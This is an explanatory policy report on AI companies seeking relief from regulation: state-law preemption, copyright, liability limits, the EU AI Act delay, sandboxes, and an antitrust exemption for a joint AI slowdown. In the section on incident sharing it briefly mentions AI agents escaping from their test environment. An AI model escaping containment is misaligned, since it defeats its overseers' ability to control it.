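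Colorado gave companies their clearest victory. Its 2024 law imposed a duty of care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. In April 2026, xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case. *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, by the pseudonymous conservative blogger lockestep1776, reports that three weeks later the governor signed a replacement that dropped the duty of care and the required risk assessments but kept disclosure and recordkeeping. No court had ruled by then. The suits probably hurried the legislature, but it had already postponed the law twice, so it might have weakened the law anyway.

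The federal proposals of 2026 offered more in return than the moratorium had.

| Proposal | State rules that would give way | What developers would owe instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's submission, March 2025 | Rules on the security of frontier models | Voluntary cooperation |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most state AI regulation, for ten years | Nothing new |
| White House framework, March 2026 | State AI laws, with exceptions such as general child protection laws | Some duties to protect children, but no disclosure of frontier risks |
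| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws on AI development, for three years | Audits twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Federal duties on the same matters |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 outline | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Those duties, with wider incident reporting |

The White House framework asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, the AI blogger Zvi welcomed the framework's protections for free speech but objected that it would override state laws where they matter most, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and replace them with "essentially nothing".

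The 269-page Great American AI Act, written by a House Republican and a House Democrat, was a more serious trade. It offered audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in exchange for a three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Then 203 state legislators from 42 states, 98 of them Republicans, signed a letter against the freeze. One signer, the Utah representative behind HB 286, later said that three years is a very long time in AI.

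The same two members introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. It would limit states only in the areas where it creates federal duties, and those duties would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill therefore comes much closer than the moratorium did to exchanging state rules for federal ones. Its merit for the public depends on whether the federal duties are at least as strong as the state duties they displace, both now and after the technology changes.

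AI companies can also be much vaguer about the replacement rules they propose than about the relief they seek. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that one frontier developer's policy blueprint specified preemption far more fully than the methods for measuring risk. If Congress enacted such a plan as written, states would lose their powers at once, while someone would still have to work out the details of the federal rules.

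#### Would fifty sets of rules be so bad?

The best argument for preemption is that a developer trains a frontier model once and serves it everywhere. A state can sensibly regulate a chatbot sold to a teenager within its borders, but its rules on training a model affect users in every state. The strictest large state may therefore set policy for the whole country, even though voters elsewhere didn't elect its legislators. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. A company covered by both would have to meet New York's deadline.

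This example also shows the weakness of the argument. Reporting within 72 hours is a burden, but it satisfies both laws, so they do not contradict each other. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) has a better example from online safety. Some laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they could use to do so.

The industry's estimate of the cost is weak because it rests on CCIA's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. The trade group's chief economist calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI.

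Counting state bills also exaggerates the problem. According to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, legislators introduced 1,136 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 136, but only 26 of the new laws (about 2 percent of the bills introduced) regulated private companies' use or development of AI. Many of the others did things like fund research or set up task forces. But the number of laws doesn't measure their burden. A frontier developer might care about only two or three state laws, and complying with those could be expensive if their requirements differed.

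EPIC's Alan Butler has suggested a compromise in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and courts would settle direct conflicts case by case. The November outline of the FRONTIER Act would do part of this by making federal law a minimum standard that states could exceed, much as Amodei's November essay proposed.

A floor would give companies little relief, because developers would still have to follow New York's rules wherever those were stricter. It would also raise standards in states that have no frontier AI law. This should satisfy a company that mainly wants every rival to meet some minimum standard, but not one that wants a single rulebook. Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, has yet to win over her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must also survive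 a veto from a president who prefers light-touch regulation. Based on the November results, Democrats would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

### Copyright

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text and images, much of it under copyright. In the United States, they rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

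OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted the Trump administration to support their view that training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. OpenAI recommended in its March 2025 submission that the government weigh in on court cases and on other countries' copyright rules. Meta wanted an executive order declaring that training on publicly available data is legal. Google also defended exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Google argued in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that these exceptions spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations with data holders.

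Whether this counts as relief is debatable. If training is already fair use, a developer that wins in court hasn't been exempted from anything. But Meta was asking the president to announce an answer while it was being sued over the same question. A presidential order couldn't have changed the copyright statute, though it might have influenced judges.

OpenAI's main legal argument is that its models learn patterns from works and do not reproduce them for the public. Sag (2025), in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, similarly argues that training is a "nonexpressive" use, meaning roughly that it copies works to analyze them rather than to deliver their expression to readers. He also found that countries with very different legal traditions have moved toward allowing this kind of copying in some form.

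OpenAI also argued on national security grounds that Chinese developers will use copyrighted data regardless of American law, so if American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". I don't want to dismiss the point about competition, but the same reasoning would justify exempting American companies from any law that Chinese developers ignore.

By the same reasoning, developers could take chips or electricity without paying, since those also matter in a race with China. And many copyright holders would license their works for a fee, which would make American models more expensive but wouldn't leave them without training data.

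The first American rulings, all from 2025, gave both sides something:

- In February, a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing legal search tool. The tool was not a generative model.
- In June, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book.
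- Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

None of these decisions binds other courts. In its March 2026 framework, the White House endorsed the companies' legal position but left the question to the courts, so the companies did not get the order Meta had wanted.

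### Liability for harm

An injured person can already sue an AI company under general state law, for instance by showing that the company failed to take reasonable care. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* argues that this makes AI unlike earlier internet services, which a federal statute, Section 230, shields from many lawsuits over what their users post. Its author thinks existing liability law will work well for the next few years, but that a healthy AI industry may eventually require changes to it.

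AI companies have asked for limits on their liability. OpenAI's March 2025 plan included "liability protections" for companies that joined its voluntary partnership. According to Meyer, Google wanted federal rules that would not hold developers responsible when other people misuse their tools.

Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, and that Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have protected developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published reports on safety, security and transparency. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore have escaped liability for a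 catastrophe while still being liable for a smaller accident.

OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available to people and businesses in Illinois. Anthropic objected that a transparency law should not free companies from accountability. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, the disclosure law that Anthropic supported.

There is a reasonable case for limiting liability. A company can't easily insure against an unprecedented disaster, and juries might blame a developer for crimes it could not have prevented. The United States limits liability for nuclear accidents and some vaccine injuries for similar reasons, but those laws also created other ways to pay victims. To qualify for the Illinois bill's protection, developers reportedly had only to publish reports and avoid the worst kinds of misconduct.

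Such a shield can remove a developer's financial incentive to take precautions. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It would prevent 0.5 percent × $5 billion = $25 million of expected harm, so a court would probably consider a developer careless for skipping it. A developer that victims can sue therefore saves money by installing the safeguard. Under a bill like SB 3444, a developer that had published its reports and was careless but not reckless would owe nothing, so it would save $10 million by leaving the safeguard out.

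Liability may not deter a developer that cannot pay the full damages, though. If a smaller developer could pay only $500 million before going bankrupt, its expected damages from skipping the safeguard would be 0.5 percent × $500 million = $2.5 million. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the threat of a lawsuit would not be enough to make the developer adopt it.

In a passage of his November essay that Zvi quotes, Amodei wrote that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". This is close to the opposite of SB 3444, under which publishing the right documents would have been part of a defense. Amodei also thinks that liability alone cannot ensure safety, and wants regulation as well.

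### The EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products were due to apply from August 2027.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause. CCIA's European branch, whose members include large American technology companies, also called for a delay. The Commission publicly refused, but four months later it proposed a delay as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

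The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They delayed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028. They also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

The companies had a good practical argument for a delay, because the technical standards for compliance were late and a company that guessed wrong might have had to redo expensive work. But job applicants and borrowers will wait longer for protection because standards bodies, in which companies take part, missed their deadlines. The new bans address a different problem, so they don't compensate for the delay.

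The postponement gave frontier developers limited relief, because their separate duties for general-purpose models had already started to apply in August 2025. It helps them mainly when they sell high-risk systems themselves, or when the rules lead their customers to put off buying models for high-risk uses.

American companies have also asked Washington to push back against foreign rules. OpenAI wanted the government to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American AI companies. Google wanted it to oppose laws that would force companies to reveal trade secrets, and to establish a norm that only a company's home government may evaluate its models in depth. That norm would prevent wasteful duplicate testing by dozens of governments, but it would also make Europeans rely on American testing even when the American government doesn't require any.

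### Waivers from federal rules

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product under relaxed rules while a regulator watches. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act to create one for AI. A company could ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal regulation for two years, and would have to describe its product's risks and how it planned to reduce them. The company could renew a waiver up to four times, for a total of ten years, and the office could overrule an agency that refused one. Congress has not passed the bill.

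Later that month, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2025) asked companies and the public which federal rules the government should reform to promote AI. OpenAI (2025) wrote to the office in October and praised the Energy Department for streamlining state-by-state processes that delayed new energy infrastructure. The White House's 2026 framework also endorsed regulatory sandboxes.

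Sandboxes make most sense where an old rule assumes that a human does the work, or where nobody knows whether the rule is necessary. A temporary waiver can then produce evidence that the regulator would otherwise lack. Critics of Cruz's bill, such as the consumer group Public Citizen, say it would turn the public into test subjects. The length of the waivers supports this objection, since ten years is a long time for an experiment. The bill would also give the final decision to an office that promotes AI and knows less about medical devices, for example, than the agency that regulates them.

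OpenAI's own requests in March 2025 were more modest. It wanted a sandbox for start-ups, and possibly a temporary waiver from FedRAMP, the program that checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. OpenAI complained that approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months under commercial practice. Vendors would still have to meet the program's continuous monitoring requirements during the waiver, so monitoring would have temporarily replaced prior approval.

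The company also wanted a faster permanent path to approval. It suggested, as one criterion, that a vendor's model rank in the top 20 on a recognized test of AI capability. This would have favored leading developers such as OpenAI, and it is a strange criterion for a security program, because a model's score doesn't show how safely its maker stores government data.

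## Do AI companies need an antitrust exemption to slow down together?

AI companies probably don't need an antitrust exemption to warn each other about dangers or design safety tests together, but they may well need one, or a law that makes it unnecessary, to agree on how fast their models will improve. The debate in autumn 2026 often failed to distinguish between these activities. Officials who said existing law was flexible enough mostly had shared research and warnings in mind, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wanted competitors to limit their progress.

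### What Amodei asked for

In the second step of his September plan, Amodei wanted frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". He hoped the US government would mediate between the companies, but wrote that if it preferred not to take part, it would still need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

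Amodei thought government help was necessary because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. He argued that coordinating their pace could give developers an extra year or two to work on safety without giving up their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

It is unclear how much the waiver would have covered. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei suggested that companies might jointly limit the computing power they use for training, how they structure training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Permission to discuss such limits would not obviously include permission to adopt them. By October, the companies were asking Congress and regulators for more. Koenig describes a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

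OpenAI's Sam Altman, by contrast, said the companies could start without an exemption or new legislation, and his colleague Chris Lehane said they didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. Lehane also confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because Lehane was defending talks about safety and Amodei was also thinking about a joint slowdown.

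### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts have long read to mean unreasonable restraints. The section covers only agreements, so Anthropic can delay its own model for a year without violating it, but takes a legal risk if it and Google promise each other to delay.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or restrict output are illegal per se, which means the competitors lose even if they had a good reason and nobody can measure the harm. Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, the defendants can answer with its benefits to competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits. Defendants usually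 win under the rule of reason, so the judge's choice between the two approaches often decides the case.

A pact to slow AI fits neither category neatly. Holland & Knight thinks a court could call it an output restriction. But the pact would slow improvements to the companies' products without reducing the number of subscriptions they sell or questions they answer. Judges also tend to avoid the per se rule for arrangements they haven't seen before. On the other hand, AI companies compete largely by improving their models, so the pact would restrict the kind of competition that matters most to their customers.

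Safety is a weak antitrust defense because of a 1978 case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners on buildings and bridges, endangering the public. The Supreme Court held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so competitors could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. It therefore did not examine whether the society was right about the danger.

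Amodei's argument for pacing is very similar, since he thinks competition pushes companies to build powerful systems before they can control them. To defend a pact in court, the companies would have to show that it helps competition. They could say, for instance, that a common safety test lets hospitals compare models and makes them more willing to buy one. That defense is much harder to make for a slowdown meant to relieve competitive pressure.

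Judges might still look for a way around the 1978 engineers' decision if companies brought them strong evidence of an approaching catastrophe, but a company's lawyers could hardly advise it to count on that. An unnamed antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that antitrust agencies are not competent to weigh safety against competition, and that the 1978 decision arguably rules it out.

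### The carmakers and smog

There is good reason to be suspicious when competitors cooperate on a public danger. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to delay devices that reduce air pollution. The companies had started working together on smog in the 1950s and had agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging royalties. But according to the government, they had also agreed that no company would install a new device before the others did.

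Carmakers had told California, for example, that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964, the state approved devices from four outside suppliers, which triggered a legal requirement for exhaust controls on the 1966 models. The carmakers then found they could have their own systems ready in time. They denied conspiring and settled in October 1969 without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the accusation was true. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and made them license their existing patents for free.

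The comparison with AI is imperfect because the carmakers allegedly held back a safeguard, while AI companies would be holding back a technology that might be dangerous. An AI pact would be closer to the smog case if the companies agreed not to adopt an expensive safeguard until all of them did. Executives who meet regularly to discuss the pace of AI could easily reach such an understanding too.

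Outsiders would also find it hard to tell which kind of agreement the companies had made. When an AI developer says a model isn't ready, its rivals and the public mostly depend on its own account. In California, the outside suppliers provided an independent check on what the carmakers said was possible. Talks about pacing would need a similar check, such as government officials in the room or evaluators who don't report to the companies.

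### Four agreements and their legal risks

Suppose that the leading AI companies are considering four agreements, which lawyers would probably find increasingly worrying.

An agreement to share data on security incidents carries the least antitrust risk. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could tell its rivals how its agents escaped from their test environment, which warning signs its staff missed, and how to fix the security flaw. Each company would still decide for itself what to build and when to release it. Mondaq groups incident reports and model vulnerabilities with ordinary cybersecurity warnings, which the antitrust agencies have long tolerated. The companies would mainly have to leave out commercial secrets, such as an unreleased model's abilities and launch date, which could help rivals coordinate their plans.

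A common safety test carries more antitrust risk. Companies might, for example, share a test of whether a model will help a criminal break into a hospital's network. If they only publish their scores, customers learn something useful and no company gives up any freedom. If they also agree not to release a model that fails, they restrict themselves, but they could defend the agreement under the rule of reason, especially if the test measures a real danger and any developer can take it.

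The main danger with tests is that established companies will use them to keep competitors out. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with 230 new members to keep a plastic rival out of its model electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390. The plastic conduit's maker sued for antitrust damages and eventually won in the Supreme Court. AI companies could do the same more quietly. Google could easily afford a test that costs $5 million to run, but the expense might keep a start-up out of the market.

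A joint 90-day wait before releasing a model is much riskier. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and completes its safety tests on 31 March. It could release the model on 1 April if there were no pact, but the pact would make it wait until 30 May, 60 days after the model passed its tests. Meanwhile, its rivals would feel less pressure to catch up. The companies could say that the extra time might reveal problems the tests had missed, but a court would ask why they hadn't agreed on better tests and let each company choose its own release date. Since the pact directly ends competition over timing, a judge might well treat it as illegal per se.

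This 90-day wait differs from the one in Amodei's November proposal, which would delay only the use of a model to improve later ones, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains. A statute would require that delay, and a company could still release the model to customers during it.

A joint cap on training compute comes closest to a classic cartel. Suppose four companies each plan a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations and agree to stop at 10²⁷. Each would save roughly two-thirds of its run's computing cost and know that the others could not pull ahead by spending more. The company with the best model might keep its lead longer. The four would also need fewer chips, so Nvidia could complain that its largest customers had agreed to buy less. To make sure nobody cheated, they would have to show each other or a shared monitor their training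 plans, which are among their most sensitive secrets.

The companies could reply that a cap covers only the most dangerous training runs and leaves them free to compete on better algorithms. That argument would help them in court, but the freedom to compete on algorithms would make the cap less useful for safety, since better algorithms can also produce dangerous abilities.

The agreements that would slow a race most are therefore the most likely to be illegal. Incident reports might make each company more careful, but each would still have the same reasons to hurry. A cap with reliable monitoring could change those reasons. So Amodei was right to expect legal trouble for the second step of his plan, though companies can probably do a good deal of safety work together under existing law.

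### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Elon Musk's xAI) in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for an injunction and triple damages.

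Stan reports that the plaintiffs base their case almost entirely on what executives said in public, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis accepted by endorsing it the same day. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the plan was legally risky, and that Altman's decision not to wait shows they went ahead anyway.

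The plaintiffs think the coordination began earlier. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The employees had asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself but object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint.

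The plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement and that they lost something because of it, and both are difficult. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007, the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to offer facts that suggest an agreement, because competitors often behave alike without one. Lehane's confirmation that three of the companies were working together helps the plaintiffs, but the three might have been comparing safety tests. Musk publicly praised an essay, but that doesn't mean he promised to train smaller models. As for the loss, it would be difficult to establish how much better the chatbots would have been by now without the alleged pact.

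Even a weak suit can frighten a company, because the potential damages are large. Suppose the four companies have 20 million subscribers in total, and a jury decides that a year of slower progress made each subscription worth $1 a month less. The loss would be 20 million × $1 × 12 = $240 million, which the court would triple to $720 million. Any one of the companies could have to pay the whole sum, including the part owed to its rivals' customers.

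SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and send the claims against it to arbitration, a private alternative to court. The plaintiffs objected in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In mid-November, the judge refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural, so we can't infer from it whether the judge thinks the companies broke the law.

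### What the enforcers think

Stanley Woodward, who has overseen the Justice Department's Antitrust Division since the summer, thinks existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety. He invited frontier developers to bring him specific concerns and promised they "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq. The department was also considering new guidance.

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that real cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't forbid it. He also denied that AI companies have to coordinate to make safe products. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair under Biden, argued that existing laws are enough to deal with dangerous or untested products. The FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suspects that the companies want protection from competitors. Officials from the Biden and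 Trump administrations rarely agree so closely on an antitrust question, and their agreement makes an exemption much less likely.

Their position has a gap, however. The defective-product laws Khan points to mostly punish a company after it has harmed someone, and Amodei is worried about harms that might be too large to compensate. Kanter's assurance covers joint safety work but offers little to companies that want to limit their progress together. They don't need a slowdown pact if each company can make its own products safe without coordinating, as Kanter believes, but they might need one if those that take the time to do so fall behind their competitors.

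Most of the experts on the Chamber of Commerce's panel also opposed a formal exemption. Several wanted guidance, partly because agencies can revise it more easily than Congress can amend a statute. One was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panelists, so their views may not represent those of antitrust lawyers generally. Still, they suggest that distrust of exemptions extends well beyond the industry's usual critics.

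### Ways to cooperate without an exemption

Miller argues that AI companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Several legal routes to cooperation already exist, although most were designed for other problems.

| Route | What the companies would get | Would it protect a joint slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A statement of whether the Justice Department currently intends to challenge a plan | Only against the department, if it approved |
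| 2014 statement on cybersecurity | Reassurance from both antitrust agencies about sharing technical warnings | No |
| Statute on joint research | The rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages for ventures that notify the agencies | Probably not |
| Statute on standards bodies | Similar protection for the body itself | No |
| Defense Production Act agreement | A defense against antitrust suits for actions under an agreement that the government approves and supervises | Possibly |
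| Federal mandate | The same legal duty for every company, with no need for an agreement | Yes, because the companies would not have to agree on anything |

To get a business review letter, companies describe what they plan to do and the Justice Department responds. In July 2020, for example, the department told six drug companies that it would not challenge their plan to share information about manufacturing capacity for COVID-19 antibody treatments, after they promised not to exchange information about prices. AI companies could ask for a letter about incident reports or a joint test. A favorable letter would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing, although judges might find it persuasive. The department can also change its position, and according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), President Trump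 nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the division that Woodward oversees.

The Justice Department and the FTC issued the 2014 statement because companies feared that warning each other about hackers would break antitrust law. The agencies said they were unlikely to object if companies exchanged technical details, such as malware signatures, but not prices or business plans. A year later, Congress went further and exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law, in a statute originally due to expire in 2025. This exemption is perhaps the best precedent for the narrow waiver that Amodei described, and it shows that Congress can limit an exemption to one kind of information.

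The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, which left companies with less clarity about what is allowed. A proposal in the legal publication Lawfare would have the agencies restore and update their guidance so that they judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. New guidance could matter even if the law stays the same. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust investigation may deter companies from clearly beneficial joint work.

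The statutes on joint research and standards offer limited help to companies that want to slow down together. Congress passed the research law in 1984 to encourage companies to develop technology together, and the law specifically excludes most agreements that restrict a member's other research. A joint safety laboratory could qualify, but a promise to stop training larger models almost certainly could not. The 2004 law on standards protects standards organizations that follow open and balanced procedures but does not give the same protection to the companies that take part.

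The Defense Production Act allows something closer to what Amodei wanted. The government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors if it finds a threat to national defense and the attorney general finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Officials supervise the meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it to slow AI would stretch this power, which has mostly been used to increase supplies of things the country needs. The government would have to conclude that slower AI progress helps national defense, but Trump has argued that strict rules could help China catch up.

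Informal encouragement from the White House would not replace an exemption. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies claimed that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to raise gasoline prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for approving such agreements. The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly on joint standards, but the president's signature may not protect what they decide at those meetings.

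Under a federal mandate, companies would not need to make promises to each other. If Congress required a 60-day wait before new models could help build their successors, every company would have to obey the law, including any that preferred to race. Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Competitors may also lobby together for a law, because the Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint petitions to the government, even when the petitioners hope to hurt a rival. A mandate would not bind developers in China, so Amodei also wants tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

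A mandate would also let elected officials, who could consider people outside the industry, choose the pace, whereas an exemption would leave that choice to the companies. But Congress would have to pass a mandate, and Trump could veto it. Companies that believe they have only months to act have some reason to look for a faster route.

### The position in December 2026

By early December, AI companies had no exemption, and the Justice Department had not announced the guidance that Woodward's officials were considering. The *Buist* case was still at an early stage. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies had questioned the waiver, according to PYMNTS. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* reports that the French developer Mistral accused some established companies of using the moment to consolidate their position. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao,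 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

Amodei's November essay mainly called for a federal mandate. In the meantime, Anthropic has postponed the first phase of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It doesn't need an antitrust waiver to do this as long as it makes the decision alone. The *Buist* plaintiffs may try to present the delay as part of the alleged pact, but they would need evidence that Anthropic expected its rivals to wait too.

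## Can a company that asks for both rules and relief be believed?

Such a company can be believed up to a point. A company can sincerely want a law that binds its whole industry and also want relief from a rule that gets in the way of safety, so asking for both does not prove bad faith. But some requests are much more credible than others. Anthropic's request for a narrow antitrust waiver fits its stated aim, and the company has made some sacrifices on its own. The liability limits that OpenAI supported in Illinois are hard to connect to any safety aim. Requests to override state laws fall in between, and their credibility depends on what the companies would accept in exchange.

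### The case for suspicion

When companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off", FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said at Georgetown University in September, as The Indian Express reports. Regulation can keep new competitors out of a market, and an antitrust exemption can let the companies already in it stop competing with each other.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a September 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, likewise argued that Dario Amodei's doomsday fears were convenient for his business.

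Aidan Gomez of Cohere called Amodei's plan the "latest in a string of recent efforts by Silicon Valley incumbents" to shape AI regulation. Even sincere companies may write rules that suit themselves, so his criticism doesn't depend on anyone lying.

Dave Karpf, who objects from the left, thinks Amodei believes what he says but that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He points out that Amodei wants the government to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, which would burden its rivals more than itself. He also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Unlike Ferguson and Sacks, who distrust new regulation in general, Karpf wants the government to be tougher on AI companies and objects to letting them design the rules.

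### Why an industry might want to be regulated

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). The government can give companies things they can't easily get for themselves, such as subsidies, fixed prices and control over who may enter the market. For example, Stigler noted that the agency regulating American airlines had not approved a new major carrier since 1938.

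Voters put up with this because each of them loses very little. Suppose a rule earns one company an extra $100 million a year and costs 100 million customers $2 each. The customers lose $200 million in total, twice what the company gains, but no single customer loses enough to make lobbying against the rule worthwhile. Dickinson adds that regulators of a new technology often lack expertise and have to get it from the companies they regulate.

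Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might want a rule that costs it money. Suppose a safety rule adds $1 a month to the leading AI company's cost per subscription and $4 to its smaller rivals' cost. If the rivals raise their prices by $4, the leader might raise its own by $3 and keep all its customers. It would then earn $2 more per subscription. In general, a company gains if the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its own average cost. The company doesn't have to drive anyone out of business, or lose money first as it would in a price war.

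Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the FTC, described in 1983 how people can support the same rule for moral or commercial reasons. His example was a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported it because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers benefited because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in a 2023 essay. He cast people who fear a catastrophe as the Baptists and executives who want protection from competition as the bootleggers.

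At an AI company, the same person can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Amodei may worry about bioweapons and also notice that strict rules would suit Anthropic. Yandle's comparison is still useful because it directs attention to a rule's details. The Baptists might have accepted several kinds of law against drinking, but the bootleggers needed one that closed the legal sellers and left demand intact. With an AI bill, the details to check are who has to comply, who certifies the auditors and which other laws the bill would remove.

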